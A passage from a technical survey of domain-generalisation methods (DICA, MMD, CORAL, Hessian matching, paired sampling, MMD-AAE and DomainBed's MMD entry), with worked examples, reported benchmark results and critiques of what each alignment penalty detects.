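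The gains were small. Muandet and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on ten patients and tested it on twenty others. With 1,000 cells per patient, DICA raised accuracy from 93.6% to 94.2%, but with 100 it lowered accuracy slightly. When they left out one patient at a time and used a classifier that also compares patients' overall distributions, DICA raised accuracy from 93.2% to 94.8% and reduced its spread across patients from 7.2 to 3.8 points. But that classifier needs unlabelled cells from the new patient, which strict domain generalisation doesn't allow.

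They also predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The error for the motor score was 9.58 with the raw measurements, 8.54 with kernel principal component analysis and 8.40 with DICA. Kernel principal component analysis reduces the number of features without using domains or labels, so most of the improvement came from having fewer features. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

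### Maximum mean discrepancy

Muandet and colleagues suggested adding their variance measure to a training objective to optimise the features and the classifier together. The MMD penalty does essentially this inside a neural network. It applies the kernel to the features $z$ instead of the raw inputs, and measures the distance $\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|$ between the embeddings of two feature distributions $p$ and $q$.

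*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines MMD as the largest difference between a function's average under $p$ and its average under $q$, over a class of functions that depends on the kernel. The function that gives the largest difference plays much the same role as DANN's domain classifier but needs no training. Up to scale, its value at a point is the point's average similarity to $p$ minus its average similarity to $q$.

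Multiplying out the squared distance gives three averages: similarity within $p$, similarity within $q$, and similarity between the two. For features $z_1,\dots,z_m$ from one domain and $w_1,\dots,w_n$ from another, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(w_i,w_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,w_j).$$

This version leaves out each point's similarity to itself. It is unbiased but can be negative. A common alternative keeps those terms and divides by $m^2$ and $n^2$, which makes it too large on average but never negative.

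A distance of zero implies that the distributions are equal only for some kernels. If $k$ is the ordinary inner product, the embedding is the mean, so MMD measures only the difference in means. A polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different embeddings, and Gretton and colleagues cite proofs that Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic.

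When the features lie in a closed, bounded region, zero MMD with a Gaussian kernel implies that $p$ and $q$ are identical. If the MMD is zero, every function in the kernel's class has the same average under $p$ and $q$. Multiples of these functions can approximate any continuous function to within any error $\epsilon$, so the averages of that continuous function under $p$ and $q$ differ by at most $2\epsilon$. Since $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the averages are equal. Two distributions are identical if every continuous function has the same average under both. With a characteristic kernel, zero MMD between all training domains is marginal invariance, the same condition that DANN targets with an ideal domain classifier.

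### The kernel bandwidth

This equivalence holds only at exactly zero. For a given difference, the size of the MMD depends heavily on the bandwidth $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is tiny, each point resembles only itself, and the estimate above is zero. The estimate also approaches zero if $\sigma$ is huge, because all points then look alike. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) still calls this median heuristic a common choice.

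*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) reports that the heuristic does poorly when distributions differ at a scale far from the median distance. This can easily happen in a trained network, whose features form clusters by class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, each at a single point 10 units from the others, and at a second hospital every point is shifted by 1 unit in the same direction, perpendicular to the lines joining the classes. Nine in ten pairs of examples come from different classes, so the median distance is about 10. With $\sigma=10$ the squared MMD between the hospitals is 0.006, and with $\sigma=1$ it is 0.079, about twelve times as large.

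For a very wide kernel, the squared MMD is approximately the squared distance between the two means divided by $\sigma^2$. The kernel is still characteristic, but in practice the MMD then measures little except the difference in means. This helps explain a 2015 result, cited in *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020), that the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel stops affecting a statistical test's power once it exceeds the median distance. Dividing by a larger $\sigma^2$ rescales the test statistic and its threshold together. In training, the same division weakens the penalty unless $\lambda$ is increased to compensate.

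A common remedy is to sum several kernels. *Variance-reduced Domain Adaptation using Paired Sampling* (Napoli, 2026) uses five Gaussian kernels with bandwidths from about 0.2 to 22. This mixture comes from an autoencoder method, covered in the next section, that also matches the features to a fixed prior. Lalor and colleagues also used several bandwidths and averaged over them. In their experiments on adapting from simulated to measured gamma-ray spectra, MMD raised one network's accuracy on the measured spectra from 75.4% to 90.4%.

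### CORAL

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of $d$ features has their variances on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. For two domains, Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the loss

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2\|_F^2,$$

where the squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. Since the matrix has $d^2$ entries, dividing by $d^2$ turns the sum into an average. The remaining factor of 1/4 has the same effect as a smaller $\lambda$.

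Take two hospitals with three patches each and two features per patch. The feature vectors are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) at the first hospital, and (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2) at the second. Subtracting the means, (2, 2) and (3, 3), adding up the products and dividing by $n-1=2$ gives

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_1-\Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

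The squares add up to 8, and $4d^2=16$, so the loss is 0.5. Each feature has variance 1 at both hospitals, so the loss comes entirely from the covariance between the features, which rise together at the first hospital and move in opposite directions at the second.

The second hospital's features are also higher by 1 on average, but this adds nothing to the loss. Even if its dye added 100 to every feature, the loss would still be 0.5. The original version of CORAL, from *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015), avoided this problem by normalising the features first, which set both means to zero. Deep CORAL omits this step, so versions for domain generalisation usually add the difference between means. Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, accordingly list CORAL as matching both features and covariances.

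With $C$ training domains, each batch contains examples from all of them, and the penalty averages over all pairs. If $m_i$ is the mean feature vector of domain $i$ in the batch, one such penalty is

$$\Omega = \frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\frac1d\|m_i-m_j\|^2 + \frac{1}{4d^2}\|\Sigma_i-\Sigma_j\|_F^2\Big).$$

The number of pairs grows from 3 with three hospitals to 4,950 with 100 domains. Hemati and colleagues avoid this growth in their own method by measuring each domain's distance from the average over domains. For squared distances, the two calculations differ only by the constant factor $2C/(C-1)$, so CORAL could use the faster one without losing anything. DICA's variance is therefore also the average squared MMD over all pairs, up to the same constant.

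Training can lower the CORAL loss by shrinking the features, without making them vary together in the same way at both hospitals. For a patch at the first hospital whose features deviate from the mean by $\tilde z$, the gradient of the loss is $(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2)\tilde z/(d^2(n-1))$. For the patch at (3, 3) this is (0.25, 0.25), so a training step moves it towards the mean at (2, 2). The patch at (4, 2) in the other hospital likewise moves towards that hospital's mean, so both hospitals' features shrink. In general, halving all features cuts the CORAL loss to a sixteenth, although the last layer could double its weights and make exactly the same predictions. A low CORAL loss is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless one also checks the scale of the features.

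Sun and Saenko tested the CORAL loss in domain adaptation, on photographs of 31 kinds of office object. It raised average accuracy over six pairs of domains from 70.1% to 72.1%. For one pair, the covariance distance in a network trained without the loss grew to at least 100 times that in a network trained with it.

### The link to gradient and Hessian matching

It isn't obvious why equal covariances should help a classifier. Hemati and colleagues offer an explanation based on the loss as a function of the last layer's weights. Suppose the same weights $\theta^*$ are optimal in two domains. If the weights deviate from $\theta^*$ by a small $\Delta$, the loss in each domain rises by about $\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For weights within a distance $r$ of the optimum, the increases in the two domains then differ by at most about

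$$\tfrac12\, r^2\,\|H_1-H_2\|,$$

with the norm being the largest stretch that the matrix applies to any vector. If the Hessians are equal, a classifier that is nearly optimal in one domain is also nearly optimal in the other.

For a yes-or-no classifier that gives a patch the probability $p$ of tumour, the Hessian is the average of $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. The average of $zz^\top$ equals $\Sigma + mm^\top$, so CORAL matches it exactly if it matches both covariances and means. CORAL leaves out the weight $p(1-p)$, which is why Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, describe it as approximate Hessian matching. The weight is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so a patch that the classifier is sure about hardly affects the Hessian but counts fully in CORAL. The approximation can therefore become poor once the classifier is confident about some patches and unsure about others.

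The explanation also assumes a shared optimum, which CORAL does nothing to produce. Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to domains without one, and their bound then includes differences in gradients and in how far each domain is from its own optimum. They assume that the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains, which would not cover a hospital with a new dye. Their method, closed-form moment alignment (CMA), penalises differences in gradients and Hessians.

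CMA averaged 71.5% accuracy on five DomainBed datasets with a small vision transformer, compared with 69.2% for plain training and 68.7% for CORAL. Much of its lead over plain training comes from Colored MNIST, where CMA scored 62.5% and plain training 54.5%. On the other four datasets, the lead averages about one point. These results also rely on choosing the settings with labelled data from the test domain, which real users would not have.

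Chen and colleagues argue that matching both gradients and Hessians is better than matching either alone, but their results do little to support this. Fishr, an older method that they say matches only Hessians, like CORAL, reached 71.2%. Fishr compares how much the gradients vary within each domain, and these gradients depend on the classifier's errors as well as on the features. CORAL ignores the errors, which may be the more important difference. However, CORAL takes less time to train. On PACS, a training step took 0.36 seconds without a penalty, 0.52 with CORAL and 0.73 with the faster version of CMA.

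### Noise in small batches

All these penalties compare whole distributions, but each training step has only a batch. For CORAL the resulting noise can be larger than the quantity it is trying to measure. Suppose $d$ features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 in both domains, so that the true CORAL loss is zero. With $k$ examples from each domain, the squared distance between the two estimated covariance matrices is on average

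$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\Sigma_1-\hat\Sigma_2\|_F^2 = \frac{2d(d+1)}{k-1},$$

whereas the squared norm of the true covariance matrix is only $d$. Sun and Saenko applied the loss to 31 outputs, with a batch size of 128. If each domain supplies 128 images, the noise is about half the squared norm. With the 512 features of ResNet-18, a small standard image network, and 32 images per domain, it is 33 times the squared norm. Real features are correlated, which makes the noise smaller relative to the squared norm, but 32 images can reveal variation in at most 31 of the 512 dimensions.

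This noise raises the expected batch loss above the true loss by an amount that grows with the spread of the features, so averaging over many steps does not remove it. Even if the domains match perfectly, the penalty keeps pushing the network to shrink its features. The version of MMD that includes each point's similarity to itself has the same bias. In the ten-class example with $\sigma=10$ and 32 examples per hospital, sampling adds an average of 0.022 to a true value of 0.006. Lalor and colleagues left out the self-similarities, which removes this bias but not the random variation from batch to batch.

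Some of the variation comes from the mix of classes in each batch. Even though Camelyon17's classes are balanced, the shares of tumour patches in two random batches of 32 typically differ by about 12 percentage points. This gap adds to the penalty as if it were a difference between hospitals, which discourages the model from using the features that detect tumours.

### Paired sampling

Napoli reduces the noise by choosing which examples appear together in a batch. The method, which he developed for adaptation, first computes the features of all examples and the overall difference between the two domains, $D=\mu_1-\mu_2$. It then pairs each example $z$ from the first domain with an example $w$ from the second so that the total of

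$$\|\varphi(z)-\varphi(w)-D\|^2$$

over all pairs is as small as possible. In a good pair, the difference between the two examples is close to the difference between the domains. A second round joins pairs whose remaining errors cancel. If the domains differ by 1 on some feature, for instance, a pair that differs by 1.2 goes well with a pair that differs by 0.8. The resulting groups of four always enter a batch together. For CORAL, the method uses covariances in the same way. Because the features change during training, it has to repeat the matching from time to time.

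In a simulation with two-dimensional normal data, pairing with small batches cut the variance of the estimated difference in means by up to three orders of magnitude compared with the next-best sampling method. Close partners are much easier to find in two dimensions than in hundreds, so the benefit in a real network is probably smaller. For larger batches, a slower method that optimises the order of the training data did better than pairing.

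Napoli then trained networks on three datasets. Spawrious contains dogs of four breeds against varying backgrounds, and Humpbacks consists of underwater recordings in which the task is to detect whale calls. The paired columns give accuracies with both rounds of matching:

| Dataset | Plain training | CORAL, random batches | CORAL, paired | MMD, random batches | MMD, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
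| Spawrious | 58.6% | 62.5% | 70.2% | 64.4% | 73.7% |
| Office-Home | 45.1% | 47.5% | 52.7% | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| Humpbacks | 84.2% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 92.1% |

Accuracy rose in all six comparisons. CORAL gained between 5 and 8 points, well beyond the standard errors, while MMD gained less than one point on Office-Home. Since the penalties did not change, this is good evidence that noisy estimates had made them less effective.

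In these experiments, however, each comparison was between a training domain and unlabelled examples from the test domain. A more precise penalty therefore brought the training features closer to those of the test domain. In domain generalisation, pairing could only make the comparison between training domains more precise, and Napoli did not test whether that improves accuracy on an unseen domain.

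## Matching domains to each other and to a fixed prior

CORAL and MMD compare the training domains only with one another, so they allow any feature distribution that the domains share. In *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2018) also choose that shared distribution in advance. Their method, MMD-AAE, uses an MMD penalty to pull the training domains together. Unlike the adversary in DANN, the one in MMD-AAE pushes the features of all domains towards a fixed distribution, the prior.

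The adversary comes from *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015). An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input into features, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from them. The 2015 method adds a network trained to distinguish these features from random samples of a chosen prior, and trains the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. The method was meant for generating data. Once the features follow the prior, the decoder can turn a random sample from the prior into a new image. MMD-AAE keeps these components but uses the prior to shape features for classification.

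### The objective and its updates

MMD-AAE has four networks: the encoder $g$, which serves as the feature extractor, the label classifier $f$, the decoder $r$ and the adversary $a$. Training looks for a solution of

$$\min_{f,\,g,\,r}\;\max_{a}\;\; L_y + \lambda_r L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_m R_{\text{MMD}} + \lambda_a J.$$

$L_y$ is the ordinary label loss. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between each input $x$ and its rebuilt version $r(g(x))$. $R_{\text{MMD}}$ averages the MMD between the features of different training domains. The last term compares the features with the prior $p$:

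$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\log a(z) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\log\big(1-a(g(x))\big).$$

The adversary's output $a(z)$ estimates the probability that $z$ came from the prior. Li and colleagues use a Laplace distribution as the prior, so they can draw as many samples as training requires.

Training alternates between two updates. Each round starts with a batch of labelled examples from every training domain and a batch of random vectors from the prior.

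1. With the other three networks fixed, the optimiser adjusts the adversary to raise $J$. Its outputs move towards 1 for the random vectors and towards 0 for the features.
2. With the adversary fixed, the optimiser adjusts the encoder, decoder and label classifier to lower the whole objective. The label classifier affects only $L_y$ and the decoder only $L_{\text{rec}}$, while the encoder has to balance all four terms.

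After training, only the encoder and the label classifier remain in use.

For the best possible adversary, the calculation that gave DANN's divergence gives

$$\max_a J = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,\bar q),$$

where $\bar q$ is the distribution of the features with all training domains pooled. Since the adversary never receives a domain label, it can't detect differences between domains that cancel out in the pool. Suppose that one feature is always negative at the first of two hospitals and always positive at the second, and that the two halves together form an exact Laplace distribution. The adversary then does no better than chance, although the sign of the feature identifies the hospital every time. The MMD penalty detects this difference immediately. With a Laplace distribution of scale 1, the two hospitals' means are 2 units apart.

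The MMD penalty has the opposite limitation, because it is zero whenever the domains have the same feature distribution, whatever that distribution is. If both terms reach their minimum and the kernel is characteristic, every training domain's features follow the prior, which is marginal invariance with an added constraint on the shape of the shared distribution.

The reconstruction loss works against this. The decoder receives only the features, so if they have the same distribution at every hospital, its outputs do too. Reconstruction therefore can't be perfect when the original patches differ in distribution between hospitals. Suppose that the amount of dye averages 0 at one hospital and 1 at another. The rebuilt patches must have the same average $m$ at both, so the mean squared errors are at least $m^2$ and $(1-m)^2$, and their average is at least 0.25 whatever the value of $m$. Keeping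 information about the dye in the features thus lowers the reconstruction loss but raises the MMD penalty, and the weights $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_m$ set the balance between the two.

### Why add a prior?

Li and colleagues argue that features matched only to one another may overfit the training domains. An encoder trained on data from three hospitals may learn a transformation that makes those three look alike but doesn't align data from a fourth. They expect the features to be more general if they are also matched to a prior that doesn't depend on any particular hospital.

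Matching the training domains to a fixed prior doesn't guarantee that an unseen domain will match it too, because the adversary constrains the encoder's output only on patches from the training hospitals. Suppose a measurement has a standard normal distribution at every training hospital, and the prior is a Laplace distribution with scale 1. The encoder can map each value to the value at the same percentile of the prior, so that the features from every training hospital follow the prior exactly. At an unseen hospital where the measurement is one standard deviation higher, the same encoder produces features with a median of 1.15 instead of 0, and 84% of them are positive instead of half. The shift between hospitals remains, and because the mapping is reversible, the features also keep all the information in the measurement.

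The prior could still help in practice by restricting the encoder. Three hospitals could share many different feature distributions, and ruling out most of them is a form of regularisation, which often reduces overfitting. A fixed prior also has a definite scale. As the previous section explained, a network can lower its CORAL loss by shrinking all its features, and this also lowers the MMD when the kernel's bandwidth is fixed. But features shrunk to half their size no longer follow a Laplace distribution of scale 1, so the adversary can distinguish them from samples of the prior, which raises the encoder's loss. The prior could therefore help by making the MMD penalty harder to evade, whether or not it resembles the unseen domain.

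The choice of prior affects what the features look like. Li and colleagues compared priors and used the Laplace distribution for their main method. It has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so it favours sparse features, most of which are close to zero for a given input while a few are large. With the standard deviation held equal, three common choices compare as follows:

| Prior | Share of values within 0.1 standard deviations of zero | Share beyond 3 standard deviations |
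|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 13.2% | 1.4% |
| Normal | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| Uniform | 5.8% | 0% |

None of these priors has separate clusters for separate classes, so matching them can make classification harder. If the sign of one feature distinguishes tumour from normal patches, the label loss pushes its values away from zero, while the adversary pushes them towards a Laplace distribution, which is densest at zero. This conflict arises even when all the hospitals are identical. It is milder with many features, because the classifier can combine small differences in several of them.

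### Results on VLCS

The main test was VLCS, the collection of photographs from four older datasets. Each dataset in turn was the unseen domain, and the published accuracies are averages over 20 random splits of the data. The network learned from precomputed features of the photographs. Public code for the method, YuqiCui's *MMD_AAE*, takes DeCAF features, which are vectors that an earlier image network computed. The encoder therefore transforms these fixed vectors, and the decoder reconstructs them instead of the photographs.

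MMD-AAE averaged 72.3%, compared with 70.2% for the best baseline, CCSA. CCSA pulls examples of the same class together across domains and pushes examples of different classes apart. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected the accuracies for each unseen domain from the earlier literature, along with those of D-MTAE, an older method that also uses an autoencoder:

| Method | Caltech101 | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
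|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-AAE | 94.4% | 62.6% | 64.4% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
| CCSA | 92.3% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| D-MTAE | 89.1% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 68.6% |

(Their own table gives CCSA's average as 65.0%, which doesn't fit its four accuracies.)

MMD-AAE beat CCSA by 5.3 points on SUN09, 2.1 on Caltech101 and only 0.5 on each of the other two datasets, so SUN09 accounts for nearly two thirds of the total gain. If we treat the four datasets as a sample of possible new domains, the average gain of 2.1 points has a standard error of 1.1 and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 5.7, so four domains are too few to show that MMD-AAE would beat CCSA on another.

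MMD-AAE's baselines also omitted a published method that scored higher than CCSA. The same collection of results includes 72.1% for DBADG, which Da Li, Yongxin Yang and colleagues published in 2017. DBADG gives the network extra parameters for each training domain and sets them to a neutral value for an unseen one. The 0.2-point difference between MMD-AAE and DBADG doesn't show which is better, because the two figures come from separate papers, but including DBADG makes MMD-AAE's apparent lead over earlier work much smaller.

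The collected accuracies have no error bars, but later experiments allow a rough estimate. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their VLCS experiments three times, the standard error was 0.3 points for plain training and 0.9 for a method that used the MMD penalty, so single repetitions had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1.6 points. If the results of MMD-AAE varied as much from split to split, the difference between two averages over 20 splits would have a standard error of about 0.2 to 0.5 points. The lead of 2.1 points over CCSA would then be at least four standard errors, so the choice of splits alone probably doesn't explain it. The estimate is crude because the later experiments used a different network and varied the training settings. The 20 splits also reuse the same photographs, so they aren't fully independent.

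More important, repeating the splits measures only the randomness of training on these four datasets, not how large the lead would be on other domains.

The comparison with CCSA also does not show which part of MMD-AAE helped. CCSA has no decoder or prior, and it aligns the domains in a different way, so MMD-AAE's lead could come from the MMD penalty, the autoencoder, the prior or details of training. Measuring the prior's contribution would require comparing the full method with a version that lacks only the prior.

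### Results on rotated digits

There are also figures for Rotated MNIST, where each domain contains handwritten digits at one angle. According to the results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected, MMD-AAE averaged 89.8%, CCSA 89.1% and D-MTAE 87.6%. The accuracies for the separate angles allow a rough check of the argument for the prior:

| Unseen angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
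| MMD-AAE | 83.7% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 85.2% | 95.9% | 81.2% |
| CCSA | 84.6% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 82.9% | 94.8% | 82.1% |

MMD-AAE beat CCSA by 1.1 to 2.3 points at the four middle angles, where the training domains include both smaller and larger rotations. MMD-AAE did 0.9 points worse at both 0° and 75°, where the model has to extrapolate. If the prior mainly stopped the features from overfitting the training domains, its benefit should be largest at these two angles. The comparison is only suggestive, because CCSA differs from MMD-AAE in much more than the prior and the differences in accuracy are again small.

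The test was also easier than it looks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the usual version of Rotated MNIST builds every domain from the same 1,000 digits, so a model tested on a digit at 45° has already been trained on that digit at other angles, with its label. They regard this as a leak of test data, so they used different digits for each angle in DomainBed.

### The "MMD" entry in later benchmarks

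Anyone looking up MMD-AAE's results in later comparisons will probably find a row labelled "MMD". The documentation for Facebook Research's *DomainBed* (2020) credits this entry to Li and colleagues and links to their paper, but the entry is a much simpler method than MMD-AAE. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as matching the MMD of feature distributions. In their appendix, they describe MMD-AAE as using both MMD and a generative adversarial network, which is trained with an adversary that compares real and generated samples.

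The settings also suggest that DomainBed's MMD entry has no decoder or adversary. The entry has only one setting of its own, gamma, which defaults to 1. DANN has settings for its adversary's learning rate, its regularisation and the number of adversary updates per step. The code for *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which builds on DomainBed, gives MMD and CORAL the same single setting. CORAL has no kernel, so gamma must be the penalty weight, not a kernel bandwidth. A version with a decoder and an adversary would need at least two more weights.

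The benchmark entry thus keeps the label loss and the MMD penalty:

| Part of the objective | MMD-AAE | "MMD" in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss | Yes | Yes |
| MMD between training domains | Yes | Yes |
| Decoder and reconstruction loss | Yes | No |
| Adversary and Laplace prior | Yes | No |

DomainBed's "MMD" entry scored 76.7% on VLCS, slightly below plain training. This is higher than MMD-AAE's 72.3%, but DomainBed trains a larger network, ResNet-50, on the photographs themselves and alters them at random during training, so the difference doesn't show that dropping the decoder and the prior helped. The entry's low rank also doesn't refute the claim that a fixed prior adds something to the MMD penalty, because it is evidence only about the penalty on its own.

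DomainBed did not test the full method, so its results do not indicate whether adding a decoder and a fixed prior would help a stronger network. The suite now includes a different method with a fixed target. Uniform Risk Minimization, which Krishnamachari and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims for uniformly distributed features.

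## What each penalty asks the model to ignore

DANN penalises any difference between domains that its domain classifier can find in the features, however small. CORAL and MMD penalise particular differences according to their size. A network can therefore have a CORAL loss of zero even when a domain classifier can identify the hospital every patch came from. A network can also have features that are almost identical across hospitals and still receive DANN's maximum penalty.

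In both kinds of method, the domain labels determine which differences the model is asked to ignore. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on simulated control tasks with four backgrounds and used the background as the domain label, so the reversed gradient pushed background information out of the features. In all four tasks, these agents earned more reward on two new backgrounds than agents trained without the domain classifier. The domains differed only in background, so hiding the domain did not hurt performance. Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their dye, so either penalty can remove information about the label along with information about the dye, as the next section explains.

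### Test functions

MMD is the largest difference between a test function's averages in two domains. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study all distances of this form:

$$d_{\mathcal T}(P,Q) = \sup_{t\in\mathcal T}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,t(z)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,t(z)\Big|.$$

The set $\mathcal T$ contains the permitted test functions. Linear functions with a weight vector of length at most 1 give the distance between the two means. Functions whose norm under a kernel is at most 1 give MMD, and these functions are smooth when the kernel is Gaussian.

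CORAL's test functions are essentially polynomials of degree two. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* describes MMD with the kernel $(1+z^\top z')^2$ as similar to CORAL, and multiplying out the kernel shows how similar:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\,\|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \|S_1-S_2\|_F^2,$$

where $m_i$ is the mean feature vector of domain $i$ and $S_i$ is the average of $zz^\top$. If the means are equal, the first term vanishes and the second is the CORAL loss without its constant factor.

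DANN also searches for a function that separates the domains, and the range of functions it can choose from matters just as much. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* with a related distance, which measures how well a set of yes-or-no classifiers can separate two domains. The distance between any two domains is zero if the set contains only classifiers that give every input the same answer, but if the set contains every possible classifier, the distance is zero only for identical distributions.

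MMD's resemblance to a domain classifier is exact for a particular loss. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that $d_{\mathcal T}$ is the negative of the lowest average loss that a classifier from $\mathcal T$ can achieve when the loss is proportional to the classifier's output. With such a loss, doubling the function doubles the measured difference, so the definition needs a limit on the function's size. DANN needs no such limit because its logarithmic loss can't fall below zero, so an ideal domain classifier can magnify a small difference without limit.

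With unlimited data, DANN with an ideal domain classifier and MMD with a characteristic kernel have the same optimum, where the features have the same distribution in every domain (marginal invariance). Before training reaches that point, the two penalties can give very different rankings of the same differences between domains.

### Equal means and variances

Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution at one hospital and is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability at another. It has mean 0 and variance 1 at both, so the CORAL penalty is zero, with or without a term that compares means.

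This feature doesn't help a linear domain classifier either. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from features, proves that when the means are equal, no linear classifier has a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a domain is at least the loss at the average output. For a linear classifier, the average output is the output at the mean feature, which is the same at both hospitals. Replacing the classifier with that constant output therefore never increases the loss.

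This result applies to the loss, not to accuracy. The rule "if the feature is at least 1, choose the second hospital" is correct 67% of the time, but a linear classifier trained to minimise cross-entropy ends up with a weight of zero on the feature, so the feature extractor receives no gradient from it.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the proof to polynomials, showing that a classifier of degree $N$ gains nothing if all moments up to order $N$ agree. Here even a cubic classifier fails, because the third moment is zero at both hospitals. The fourth moment is 3 at the first hospital and 1 at the second. A degree-four polynomial can use this difference, since $(z^2-1)^2$ averages 2 at the first hospital and is always 0 at the second.

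A flexible network can do much better. The rule "if the feature is within 0.01 of $1$ or $-1$, choose the second hospital" is right for every patch from the second hospital and 99% of patches from the first. Narrower intervals bring the error as close to zero as desired, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2\approx 0.693$, its maximum for two domains.

MMD with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 also detects the difference, but assigns it a small value. The average similarity is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.5774$ within the first hospital, $(1+e^{-2})/2\approx0.5677$ within the second and $e^{-1/4}/\sqrt2\approx0.5507$ between them. This gives

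$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx 0.5774+0.5677-2\times0.5507 \approx 0.044.$$

Two standard normal distributions whose means are 0.48 apart have the same squared MMD. For these, the best domain classifier would identify the hospital only about 60% of the time, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be about 0.028. The ideal DANN penalty therefore differs by a factor of 25 between two cases with the same MMD penalty.

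Deep networks can learn from differences of this kind in real images. Quirke and Belrose altered pictures from standard datasets until the classes had almost the same means and covariances, while keeping each picture close to the original, so the objects were still easy to recognise. On some datasets, convolutional networks learned the classes faster from these pictures than from pictures in which only the means were equal. The experiment concerns classes and raw pixels, not domains and trained features, but it shows how much information can remain when means and covariances are nearly uninformative.

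### Tiny differences that identify the domain

Now suppose that the feature is always 0 at one hospital and always 0.01 at the other. A domain classifier with a threshold at 0.005 is always right, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is again $\log 2$. The squared difference in means is only 0.0001, and the covariance loss is zero because the feature doesn't vary within either hospital. Widening the gap changes the alignment penalties but not the divergence:

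| Gap between hospitals | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Squared difference in means | Squared MMD, bandwidth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 100 | 2.00 |

Sriperumbudur and colleagues regard this sensitivity to distance as an advantage of MMD when distributions don't overlap. *DeepMatch* (2018), which presents a method for making groups comparable in causal studies, avoids total variation for a similar reason. It points out that total variation, which is also based on unrestricted test functions, stays at its maximum between two samples of continuous data however one weights the individual points.

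A Gaussian kernel loses this advantage when the gap is large compared with the bandwidth. At a gap of 10, the squared MMD is already at its maximum of 2, so widening the gap further barely changes it, whereas the squared difference in means keeps growing. *Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2019) warns that the gradients of the MMD can then become too small for learning.

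Whether a gap of 0.01 should be penalised depends on how much it changes the label classifier's output. If the classifier is a single linear layer with a weight of 1 on this feature, the gap changes the output by only 0.01, and a near-zero penalty seems reasonable. If the weight is 1,000, the output changes by 10, which could easily reverse a diagnosis. The alignment penalties depend only on the features, so they are the same in both cases.

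### Smaller features, same predictions

Shrinking the features, as described earlier for CORAL, lowers some penalties without changing the model's predictions. If a network divides its features by 10 and multiplies its final weights by 10, its predictions stay the same, but the squared difference in means falls 100-fold and the covariance loss 10,000-fold. The DANN penalty doesn't change, because an ideal domain classifier multiplies its own weights by 10 and does as well as before.

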